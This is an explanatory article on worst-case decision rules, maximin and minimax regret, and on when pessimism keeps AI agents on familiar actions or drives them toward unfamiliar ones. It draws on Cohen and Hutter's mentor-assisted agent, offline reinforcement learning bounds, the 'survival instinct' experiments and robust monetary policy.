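# When worst-case reasoning drives AI agents toward unfamiliar actions

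## What worst-case reasoning is and why people expect it to produce caution

Worst-case reasoning is a way of making decisions when nobody knows how likely each outcome is. An agent (a person, a government or a computer program) considers the worst plausible result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the idea between 1939 and 1950. Economists and engineers now use it for planning, and designers of AI systems use it to keep programs from relying too heavily on their own estimates.

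Worst-case reasoning has a reputation for caution. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, call it "inherently conservative", and *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls it "intentionally ultra-conservative". Such descriptions can lead people to expect that an agent reasoning this way will stay with what it knows. It often does, but the rule contains no term for familiarity, and in some problems it leads the agent to choose unfamiliar actions.

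### Options, scenarios and the uncertainty set

The agent has a set of options, *C*. It doesn't know something that matters, so it lists scenarios. Each scenario is a hypothesis about how the world works or what is valuable, complete enough to fix the value of every option. The value of option *c* if scenario *s* is true is *w(c, s)*. The agent takes the worst case over a set of scenarios called the uncertainty set, *S*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the economists' term "state space" for this set and describes it as a list of "known unknowns". In the theory, this list is assumed to be complete.

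Occasionally the problem itself determines the list of scenarios. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, retells the mathematician Richard Bellman's puzzle about a hiker who walks one mile into a forest, at a right angle to a straight road, takes a nap and wakes with no idea which way the road lies. The road must be tangent to a circle of one mile's radius around the hiker, so the uncertainty set is every line tangent to that circle. Walking a mile out and then following the circle guarantees reaching the road within about 7.28 miles; the best possible path guarantees it within about 6.40. In economic policy, the problem doesn't determine the set. Analysts start from a benchmark model and include every model sufficiently close to it, and how close is partly a matter of judgement. That judgement matters a lot because, as Anderson and Zachary show, when a decision consists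 of choosing *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner wrote down.

An unfamiliar option is an action, or a strength of action, on which the agent has little or no data. A baseline is a known policy or option that the others are compared with, such as the status quo or, for a program that learns from records, the policy that produced those records.

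### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is the plain form of worst-case reasoning. For each option, find its lowest value across the uncertainty set, then choose the option for which that lowest value is highest:

$$\max_{c \in C}\; \min_{s \in S}\; w(c,s)$$

Writers who count losses instead of gains call the same rule minimax loss, or just minimax. Wald came to it through statistics, while looking for a way to choose between hypotheses without first assigning them probabilities. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the rule to a 1939 paper. *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (Wald, 1945) drew on John von Neumann's theory of two-person games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and treated Nature as the opponent. Without believing that Nature was hostile, Wald suggested that an experimenter who cannot know Nature's choice might reasonably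 "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". Wald mildly defended the rule for cases where probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and found the rule in this form far too pessimistic. Savage's alternative measures each option against the best the agent could have done. The regret of an option in a scenario is its shortfall from the best available option in that same scenario, and minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

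$$\min_{c \in C}\; \max_{s \in S}\; \Big[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\Big]$$

The name "regret" came from others. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), prefers "loss" and complains that "regret" is charged with emotion.

The two rules are easy to confuse, partly because they sometimes agree. If the best attainable value is the same in every scenario, regret is a constant minus value, so the rules must pick the same option. According to Savage, Wald regarded such problems as typical (with the best attainable value set at zero), so for some time the difference was hardly noticeable. When the best attainable value varies between scenarios, the rules can pick different options.

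### A familiar option and an unfamiliar one

In an invented example, the familiar option is worth 5 whatever happens, and the unfamiliar option is worth somewhere between 0 and 10. Three scenarios are enough to represent that range.

| | Unfamiliar option fails | It does middling well | It succeeds | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar option | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
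| Unfamiliar option | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Under maximin, the agent compares the worst payoffs, 5 and 0, and picks the familiar option. Under minimax regret, it compares the most it could miss out on with each choice. That is 5 if it stays with the familiar option and the unfamiliar one would have succeeded, and also 5 if it tries the unfamiliar option and that fails. The largest regrets are equal, so the rule gives an agent that must choose one option outright no reason to prefer either. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) gives a case with the same structure. A buyer must choose between a rugged travel camera, worth 4 both on safari and at the World Cup, and a delicate sports camera, worth 2 on safari and 6 at the World Cup. The travel camera is the better choice under maximin, but the two cameras tie under minimax regret.

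The tie depends on the numbers. Manski treats the general case of two options, A and B, each known only to lie between a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*, with every combination of values possible and neither option sure to be the better. Maximin compares the lower bounds and ignores everything above them. Minimax regret selects A when

$$U_B - L_A < U_A - L_B$$

which, rearranged, says that A's two bounds have the larger sum. In effect the rule compares midpoints. In the invented example both midpoints are 5. Lower the familiar option's value to 4 and minimax regret switches to the unfamiliar one, since staying could now cost 6 and switching could cost only 4. Maximin would hold on to the familiar option at 4, at 1, and at any value above zero. (If the agent may divide its choice, minimax regret settles the original tie by giving each option half.)

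In this table, maximin is the more cautious of the two rules. It is also the rule most people have in mind when they call worst-case reasoning cautious.

### The assumption that the familiar option is safe

The best-known attack on maximin is that it makes people too cautious. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a poor job, so maximin rules out the Chicago job however unlikely the crash and however good the job. Harsanyi adds that, by the same logic, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

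This is a strong objection to ignoring probabilities. Anderson and Zachary reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They show that if an agent weighs outcomes by probability and its risk aversion grows without limit, the worst scenario eventually outweighs all the others, as long as its probability is not exactly zero. But Harsanyi's example shows that maximin keeps people at home only if, as he assumes in parentheses, the chance of dying soon from anything other than a plane accident is zero. If the person who stays in New York could die in a gas leak, or the person who never crosses streets could die in a house fire, then both options have death as their worst outcome and maximin does not favor either.

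The payoff table above rests on the same assumption. All of the uncertainty is in the unfamiliar option's row, and the familiar option's row is flat. Suppose the agent thinks of a fourth scenario, in which the supplier behind the familiar option goes bankrupt, leaving that option worth −1 and the unfamiliar one worth 3. The familiar option's lowest value drops from 5 to −1. The unfamiliar option's stays at 0, and maximin now picks it. Nobody has learned anything reassuring about the unfamiliar option, which may still turn out to be worth nothing. (Minimax regret is unmoved: the familiar option falls short by 4 in the new scenario, less than the 5 it already risked.)

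Savage criticized maximin with an example in which the agent doubts something it already has. A person about to use their own ladder wonders whether it is defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit in any event. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is not. Maximin compares −1 with −10 and discards the ladder, the object its owner knows best. Savage objected that maximin discards the ladder whatever tests the owner runs, because any test that could miss a defect leaves the injury possible and the worst case unchanged. He thought this was enough to make maximin useless for statistics. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) makes the same complaint about treatment choice, where maximin can ignore the trial data altogether.

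Anderson and Zachary describe a disaster scenario in which every option does worse than it would in any other scenario. An agent using maximin then chooses whichever option is least bad in the disaster, even if the options hardly differ there and differ greatly in every other scenario. A small difference in the disaster scenario can therefore decide whether the agent takes a familiar or an unfamiliar action.

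People may find the safe-baseline assumption natural because many institutions build it in. Manski describes the usual convention for clinical trials that compare a new treatment with the status quo, under which doctors should keep to the status quo unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the two do equally well. That convention may be sensible, but neither maximin nor minimax regret includes it, so an agent that should favour its baseline simply because it is the baseline needs a separate instruction to do so.

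### Uncertain value and missing data

Uncertainty about an option's value is easily confused with lack of data about the option, because the two usually go together. Uncertainty about value is how widely the option's worth varies across the uncertainty set, while lack of data is how little the agent has seen of the option. Trying an option normally rules out some scenarios about it, so much-used options tend to have narrow ranges of value and untried ones wide ranges. Worst-case reasoning depends only on this range, and maximin only on its lower end. Maximin therefore leads an agent to avoid untried options when lack of data has lowered that end.

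Familiarity with an option and certainty about its value don't always go together. The buyer of the replacement ladder has never climbed it, but Savage stipulates that choosing it costs exactly 1. A contract with an unknown firm at a guaranteed price might be similar. A familiar option can also have an uncertain value. Manski separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from what econometricians call identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. A hospital might hold a hundred thousand records of its standard drug, all from patients whom doctors judged fit to take it. More records of the same kind will never show how the drug works in everyone else. Although the drug is very familiar, its value for the whole population is still known only as a range, perhaps with a bad lower end.

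### Three ways of moving toward the unfamiliar

An agent can move toward unfamiliar action in three ways, which look different from outside. The most obvious is to choose the unfamiliar option outright, as an agent using maximin does once the table includes the bankruptcy scenario. An observer can see that the agent has dropped its baseline.

An agent can also choose the unfamiliar option only part of the time, by randomising, or give it part of a budget or population. An option is a hedge if it is included because it does well in the scenarios where the agent's other options do badly. The agent may keep mostly to its baseline, but if it takes the unfamiliar action with probability one tenth, it will do so in about a tenth of its decisions over the long run.

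In the last kind of movement, the agent uses a familiar instrument more strongly than its past data cover, like a central bank that has only ever moved interest rates by half a point at a time and now moves them by three. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly an instrument works, but knows the probabilities, should respond to news less than a fully informed one would. Early work that replaced the probabilities with a worst case tended to find the opposite, that the policymaker should respond more strongly. Barlevy argues that this result is specific to the models used in that work, and that in other models worst-case reasoning weakens the response, much as in Brainard's. A stronger response is unfamiliar only when it goes beyond the range the agent has seen, and a check that looks only at which instrument the agent is using will not detect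 this.

The cases come from four largely separate fields. Robust control designs controllers that must perform acceptably under every model near a benchmark. In adversarial games, a real opponent looks for the agent's worst case, as Wald imagined Nature doing. Offline reinforcement learning trains a program on a fixed dataset with no further trials, and practitioners call it pessimism when the program acts on a lower bound or a worst plausible estimate of value. In preference learning, a system works out what people want from their choices or comparisons. The scenarios there can differ in how valuable an outcome is even when they match on what each action will do, so an action with well-documented effects may still have uncertain worth.

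## When pessimism does keep an agent on familiar ground

Pessimism keeps an agent on familiar ground, as people expect, when the worst case of a new action is worse than the worst case of carrying on as before. Theorists have designed an idealized agent so that this holds, and experimenters have seen a rougher version of it in thousands of simulated robots. Both groups are fairly explicit about the conditions required, so their work helps to show what is missing when pessimism drives an agent toward unfamiliar actions instead.

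### An agent with a mentor

Nobody can write a complete list of the bad outcomes that an advanced agent should avoid. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) therefore presents an agent that doesn't need one. The agent is a reinforcement learner, a program that chooses actions to collect reward, and it has a mentor (a human, or a policy already known to be safe) who can choose an action for it.

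The agent starts with a countable collection of world-models. Each model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the next action. It can use the whole history to do so, so the agent need never meet the same situation twice. The agent gives every model a positive starting probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each step.

The uncertainty set comes from the updated probabilities. The agent ranks the models from most to least probable and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share, β. Suppose five models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. With β at 0.9, the agent takes the first three. With β at 0.98 it takes the first four, and if the fourth predicts ruin from some plan, then that plan's worst case is now ruin. The agent picks the policy π with the best worst case over the resulting set,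 $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the discounted reward that the policy would collect on average if model ν were true, given the history before step *t*.

This is ordinary maximin over a set that changes with the evidence. On its own it would discourage exploration, so the agent would learn little, but the mentor makes up for that. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's best worst-case value is exactly zero, the lowest possible value.

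### The guarantees and their assumptions

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They assume that:

- actions, observations and rewards come from finite sets, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future reward;
- the true environment is one of the agent's world-models, and the mentor's real policy is one of its mentor-models;
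- the rewards the agent actually receives always exceed some small positive number, although its models may predict zero;
- the random margin can be arbitrarily small, and can also exceed 1.

The results describe the limit of a never-ending interaction, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. An event is any condition that a program could check from the record up to and including the latest action, such as the agent having just pressed a certain button. Write μ for the true environment, and $\mu_E$ for a model that agrees with μ until event *E* happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent gives this model at the start, then

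$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The proof relies on $\mu_E$ and the true model μ making the same predictions until *E* happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant until then. The true model's probability can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops to 1/*c* of its starting value is at most 1/*c*. With β close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays in the uncertainty set until *E* happens, and while it does, any action that would cause *E* has a worst case of zero. The agent prefers an action whose worst case is above zero, and if there is none, the mentor decides.

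This needs more assumptions about the models. The collection must contain every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and the true environment must fall within those limits. A program must also be able to check for *E* at every step without exceeding them. The limits must allow at least linear time, and the sum of two permitted running times or memory sizes must also be permitted. Designers don't have to know what *E* is, but they do have to set β high enough, which can mean extremely close to 1. If $\mu_E$ starts with a probability of one in a million and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum β of 0.99999999.

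The theorem also depends on the mentor more than it may seem to. For example (not one of Cohen and Hutter's), the event "step one million has arrived" has never happened before, is easy for a program to check, and will happen whatever the agent does. When a sufficiently pessimistic agent reaches that step, its worst case is zero for every action, including the familiar ones. All actions then tie under maximin, and the agent's definition breaks ties arbitrarily. Only the extra rule, which hands control to the mentor when the worst case is zero, stops the agent from taking an arbitrary action.

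The agent can still behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. Both actions have precedents, so pessimism doesn't stop the agent from preferring the better one.

### The price of avoiding everything new

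In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen acknowledged that nobody could run the agent and that, at a level of pessimism people could trust, it might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, commenting under the post, doubted that any method that ignores the content of human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques. Cohen also pointed out that the theorem, as worded, covers only actions that cause *E* immediately. An action that makes *E* likely later counts as an event in its own right, but it may be harder to compute and so fall outside the guarantee.

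Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), extends the approach to imitation. It shows that if an event is unlikely while a demonstrator acts, one can bound its probability while a pessimistic imitator acts, even in an environment that never resets.

A more recent design drops maximin altogether. The agent of Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, maximizes ordinary expected reward, averaged over all its world-models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. An agent used to good rewards has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over, and mentors also act at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent itself never causes an event before a mentor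 has caused it, provided that

$$L \;\geq\; 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where *K(E)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and *C* is a constant. They also bound how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, which the 2020 paper could not do.

Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the *L* that the designers need, and the bound on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to *L*. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it would pass up a beneficial result that no mentor could reach. The most useful point is that the agent stays cautious without the worst-case rule, because it gives the unknown a very low score and has somebody safe to hand over to.

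### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

An agent in offline reinforcement learning has only its fixed dataset, and usually no mentor to ask. The simplest pessimistic method scores each action by a lower confidence bound, the average reward in the data minus a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries:

$$\text{score}(a) \;=\; \hat{r}(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

Suppose a dataset contains two actions, one with 1,000 tries and the other with 4, and each try either succeeds (worth 1) or fails (worth 0). Setting *c* to 1.22 gives each action's bound at least a 95% chance of lying below that action's true success rate.

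| | Tries | Successes | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Unfamiliar action | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

An agent that compares averages picks the unfamiliar action based on four tries, while one that compares lower bounds picks the familiar action. Even four successes in four tries would not change the second agent's choice, because they would raise the unfamiliar action's lower bound only to 0.39. At a steady 75% success rate, the unfamiliar action would need about 43 tries for its lower bound to pass the familiar action's. Comparing lower bounds is again a maximin rule. The scenarios are all the combinations of success rates within the two confidence intervals, and in the worst one, each action's success rate is at the bottom of its interval.

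*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, gives a short argument for the rule. Let *a*\* be the best action and *â* the action the agent picks. If the bounds are valid, *â* is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of *a*\*. The agent therefore loses no more than the gap between the true value of *a*\* and its lower bound. The survey explains that an agent relying on averages can be misled by errors on any action, while a pessimistic agent's loss is limited by its uncertainty about the best action alone. In the example above, the loss is at most about 0.08 if the familiar action is the better one, but the guarantee is nearly worthless if the unfamiliar action is better.

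Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, work out why errors in the two directions do such different amounts of damage. Underestimating a good policy matters little if another good policy has a fair score. Overestimating a single bad policy can be enough to ruin the choice, because the agent looks for the highest score and so tends to find the mistake. They expect real tasks to make this worse, since bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data say little about most of them. If *u(π)* bounds the error in the estimated value of policy π, and α runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (full pessimism), their bound on the agent's loss is

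$$\min_{\pi}\big[\text{shortfall}(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\max_{\pi} u(\pi)$$

where the shortfall is how much worse π is than the best policy. The last term covers the policy that the data describe worst. At full pessimism it disappears. The first term grows meanwhile, so the best α usually lies somewhere in between.

Their experiments mostly agreed with this. In a small gridworld and four simplified Atari games, agents that used the estimates without adjustment did well on exploratory data and badly on data from a nearly optimal player. Pessimistic agents copied the good player and improved somewhat on more varied data. In the game Freeway, though, the pessimistic agent barely improved on copying, while the unadjusted one played nearly optimally on moderately random data. Buckman and colleagues also distinguish penalties based on uncertainty from penalties on any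 departure from the recorded behavior, which are easier to compute. The

second kind persists however much data the agent has, so an agent using it may never find the best policy. It would favor the recorded behavior even if it knew exactly what the alternatives were worth.

When actions have long-term consequences, an action's estimated value must also reflect the penalties at later steps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a version in which the agent adds an action's immediate reward to the estimated value of where it leads, then subtracts a penalty for scarce data. An action with plenty of data therefore still gets a low estimated value if it leads to a situation the data hardly cover.

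### Robots trained on the wrong reward

That long-term effect may explain a strange experimental result. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. For many of them, they replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. These agents often still learned to do the task.

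The algorithms were ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; IQL and CQL, which practitioners often use; and the decision transformer, which has no pessimism built in. The tasks included two simulated walking robots, hopper and walker2d, whose episodes end early if the robot falls. The table gives the average number of steps before an episode ended, with a maximum of 1,000. The experimenters removed the recorded falls from the data for the wrong rewards, so the fair comparison is with the true-reward column where they also removed falls.

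| Task, dataset and algorithm | Recorded behavior | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random, ATAC | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, medium, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Walker2d, medium, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d, medium, CQL | 840 | 991 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |
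| Hopper, medium-replay, IQL | 197 | 599 | 101 | 223 | 22 | 88 |

With ATAC, robots trained on a reward that penalized moving forward stayed upright about as long as any others, or longer. CQL did badly on walker2d under every wrong reward, but it also did badly under the true reward once falls were removed from the data, so the wrong rewards can't fully explain its poor results.

Agents scored well in fewer cases than they stayed upright. ATAC and PSPI generally scored well with wrong rewards where longer recordings were also better, as in the medium datasets for both walking robots. On data from near-optimal policies, all five algorithms reached expert level on walker2d and on a third robot, halfcheetah. Scores generally fell behind on the "medium-replay" data, which came from many different policies, so agents could stay within the data in many ways. On most of the halfcheetah data, scores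 also depended on the reward. That robot's episodes always last 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behavior they learned from.

Li and colleagues explain the successes as the work of a hidden constraint. The data support is the set of states and actions that occur in the training data. A pessimistic algorithm has to guard against every reward function that agrees with the labels inside the support, whatever it assigns outside. One of those functions imposes a large fine for every step outside. A policy that does well even under that function can hardly ever leave, so the algorithm behaves as if it were solving

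$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the data support}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the labelled reward, right or wrong. Nobody programs the constraint in, and it doesn't depend on the labels being correct. It also looks ahead. A program that simply copies recorded actions can follow a recording to the point where it was cut short, whereas the pessimistic agent avoids paths that lead there.

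The constraint keeps the agent on familiar ground, but whether the agent performs well depends on the data. Li and colleagues call data positively biased when the policies that do best on the wrong reward, while staying within the support, are also nearly the best on the true reward. Hopper data often have this property because the recordings stop when the robot falls. The theorem also assumes that the data cover the actions of an optimal policy, that the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and that it can find a policy that stays within the data.

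The experiments have two limitations. The decision transformer was also mostly indifferent to the reward, so indifference alone doesn't prove pessimism. For the other four algorithms, Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism from up to four settings based on performance on the real task, which someone with only the wrong reward couldn't do.

Later researchers have mostly treated the effect as a way benchmarks can mislead. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses robot-arm datasets from which agents cannot learn when rewards are random or constant. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids the walking-robot benchmark for its main tests because of what it calls the "survival instinct issue". *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports an agent's score with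 all rewards set to zero, so readers can see how much the reward contributes. In a medical application, *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports that a simulated insulin controller performed significantly worse only when all the preference labels were reversed, and offers pessimism as a possible reason.

### The conditions these results share

In all of these designs, having little data about an action lowers its score. This effect comes from models in which new events end in zero reward in Cohen and Hutter's design, and from the square-root penalty in the confidence bound. Maximin alone includes neither. A designer who left out such models, or measured uncertainty so poorly that 4 tries counted like 1,000, would lose the effect. To keep the agent on familiar ground, the score for the unknown must also be lower than the scores of the bad outcomes the agent knows about, as in Cohen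 and Hutter's design, where it is zero, the lowest possible reward.

The agent also needs a familiar option with a better worst case than the unfamiliar one. In the two-action example, suppose the familiar action had succeeded only 170 times in 1,000. Its lower bound would be 0.13, just under the unfamiliar action's 0.14, so the agent would choose the unfamiliar action under the same rule and penalties. To address this, Li and colleagues assume that the data cover an optimal policy, and Cohen and Hutter provide a mentor. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also asks a mentor when a situation is too unlike its past experience, which requires a sound measure of similarity. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain, which works only where doing nothing is safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*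 (2026), agents that start from a safe policy respect their constraints more reliably when they are made more pessimistic, but they explore less.

The guarantees hold only if the scenarios the agent considers include the true one. For Cohen and Hutter, the agent's models must include the real environment. For an offline agent, the confidence bounds must be valid and the world must still work as it did during data collection.

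Finally, keeping an agent to familiar actions helps only if those actions are good. Once a mentor has caused a catastrophe, that catastrophe has a precedent, so the safety theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause it again. Li and colleagues warn that offline agents can similarly pick up social biases from their data, and that relabelling the rewards will not easily remove them.

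## Robust control: when doing little is itself exposed to the worst case

A central bank always has the familiar option of leaving its interest rate alone or changing it only slightly. A pessimistic bank would choose that option if it had the best worst case, which depends on what the bank is uncertain about. Doing little limits the damage when the bank is unsure how strongly its interest rate affects the economy, but leaves it fully exposed when the uncertainty is about how bad things will get without its help.

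Monetary policy shows how the same worst-case rule can produce caution in one case and strong action in another, because economists have studied both kinds of uncertainty in versions of one small model.

### Brainard's damped response

The bank in Brainard's model wants some variable *y*, such as the gap between inflation and its target, to equal zero. It observes a shock *x* that would push *y* away from zero, then chooses the size *r* of its response, such as a rise in the interest rate. The result is

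$$y = x - (k + e)\,r + u$$

where *k* is the bank's best estimate of how much one unit of response lowers *y*, *e* is the error in that estimate, and *u* stands for influences the bank cannot see. The loss is *y*², so overshooting is as bad as undershooting, and a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1. A bank that knew the effect to be exactly *k* would set *r* = *x*/*k* and cancel the shock.

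Brainard assumed that the bank knows the probabilities of *e* and *u*, which are independent and average zero. If σ² is the variance of *e*, the expected loss is

$$(x - kr)^2 + \sigma^2 r^2 + \text{var}(u)$$

The first term shrinks as the response approaches *x*/*k*. The second grows with the square of the response, because a stronger action magnifies any mistake about its effect. The third is the same whatever the bank does. The best response is therefore

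$$r = \frac{x}{k + \sigma^2/k}$$

With a shock of 1, a *k* of 1 and a σ of 0.5, the bank sets its response at 0.8 instead of 1. It will miss its target by 0.2 on average, but the outcome varies less, so the expected loss (leaving out *u*) falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

Economists call this attenuation, or gradualism. Barlevy points out in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that people sometimes cite it as a general rule for coping with uncertainty, although Brainard was careful to limit it to certain kinds. Even in this model, uncertainty about *u* doesn't change the response.

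### The same bank without probabilities

Barlevy then assumes that the bank doesn't know the probabilities of the error *e*, only that *e* lies between a lower limit $e_L < 0$ and an upper limit $e_H > 0$. The bank chooses the response with the smallest worst-case loss, which economists call the robust response.

If *k* + *e* could be either positive or negative, the bank doesn't know whether raising its interest rate will lower *y* or raise it. The robust response is then zero. Barlevy offers an intuition in which an evil opponent picks the effect after seeing what the bank does. If zero is in the range, the opponent can make any response useless. If both signs are in the range, the opponent can also turn the response against the bank. Doing nothing costs *x*² in every scenario, so the opponent has no way to make it worse. (The bank decides only once, so it gains nothing from a small trial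 that would reveal the sign.)

If the bank is sure of the sign, the robust response is

$$r = \frac{x}{k + (e_L + e_H)/2}$$

The loss is a U-shaped function of *e*, so for any given response the worst case is at one end of the range. At the lower end, policy is too weak and some of the shock remains. At the upper end, policy is too strong and overshoots. As long as one of these losses is bigger, the bank can improve its worst case by adjusting *r* to reduce it. It stops when the two misses are equal:

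$$x - (k + e_L)\,r = (k + e_H)\,r - x$$

Solving this for *r* gives the formula.

In an invented example, a bank faces a shock of 1 and estimates the effect of its response at 1. If the error in that estimate is between −0.5 and 1.5, the true effect is between 0.5 and 2.5, and the robust response is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The bank then misses by at most 0.67, whereas a full response of 1 could overshoot by 1.5. If the error is instead between −0.5 and 0.1, the robust response is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Overshooting is now a smaller risk, so the bank does more than it would if it trusted its estimate. Its largest possible miss is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for a response of 1.

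When the range is symmetric around zero, the robust response matches that of a bank with no doubts. Barlevy expects this to be common when policymakers build the range from past data, unless the noise in those data is skewed. Brainard's bank would still hold back, so it would respond less than a bank following the worst-case rule.

The robust response can also change abruptly. Suppose the effect lies between 0.01 and 2. The robust response to a shock of 1 is then 0.995, but if the lower limit moves to −0.01, it drops to zero. A response of 1 would raise the worst-case loss only 2% above that of doing nothing, and it would remove the shock entirely if the effect were 1. Barlevy says such cases have a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect".

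### Uncertainty about what happens without action

In Brainard's model the uncertain quantity multiplies the response, so a response of zero removes the uncertainty. Suppose instead that the bank knows its policy works exactly one for one, but must act before learning the size of a shock that could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Doing nothing could leave it 4 away from its target. The robust response is 2, which leaves it at most 2 away. If the shock could be as large as 10, the robust response rises to 5. In this example (also invented), doing nothing no longer protects the bank from the uncertainty, and more uncertainty leads to stronger action.

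Barlevy analyses a more realistic version, in which the bank doesn't know how long shocks last. Part of each period's shock carries over from the period before:

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The persistence ρ is near 0 if shocks fade quickly and near 1 if they linger, and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise. The bank sees last period's shock but must act before seeing the current one. It follows a fixed rule, $r_t = a\,x_{t-1}$, and doesn't revise the rule as it learns. If it knew ρ, it would set *a* equal to ρ. Otherwise, it misses its target by

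$$y_t = (\rho - a)\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

In the long run, the variance of the shocks is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − ρ². If the noise has a variance of 1, the average loss per period is therefore

$$1 + \frac{(\rho - a)^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The bank cannot avoid the 1. The numerator of the fraction is the same whether the bank overestimates or underestimates persistence by a given amount, but the denominator shrinks as ρ rises. It is 0.91 when ρ is 0.3 and 0.19 when ρ is 0.9, so the same mistake makes the fraction almost five times as large at the higher value. This happens because persistent shocks build on one another, and the bank keeps missing in the same direction.

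The loss is again U-shaped in ρ, so the bank only needs to equalise the losses at the two ends:

$$\frac{(0.9 - a)^2}{0.19} = \frac{(a - 0.3)^2}{0.91}$$

Taking square roots gives 0.9 − *a* = 0.457(*a* − 0.3), so *a* is about 0.71, which is above the range's midpoint of 0.6. The table compares three rules by their avoidable loss, which is the loss beyond the unavoidable 1.

| Response to last period's shock | Avoidable loss if ρ = 0.3 | Avoidable loss if ρ = 0.9 |
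|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 0.10 | 4.26 |
| 0.60 (midpoint) | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.71 (robust) | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The worst case of doing nothing is more than twenty times as bad as that of the robust rule, even though doing nothing looks like the most cautious choice. This result depends on the bank expecting shocks to persist. If the range of ρ were centred on zero, the robust rule would also be to do nothing.

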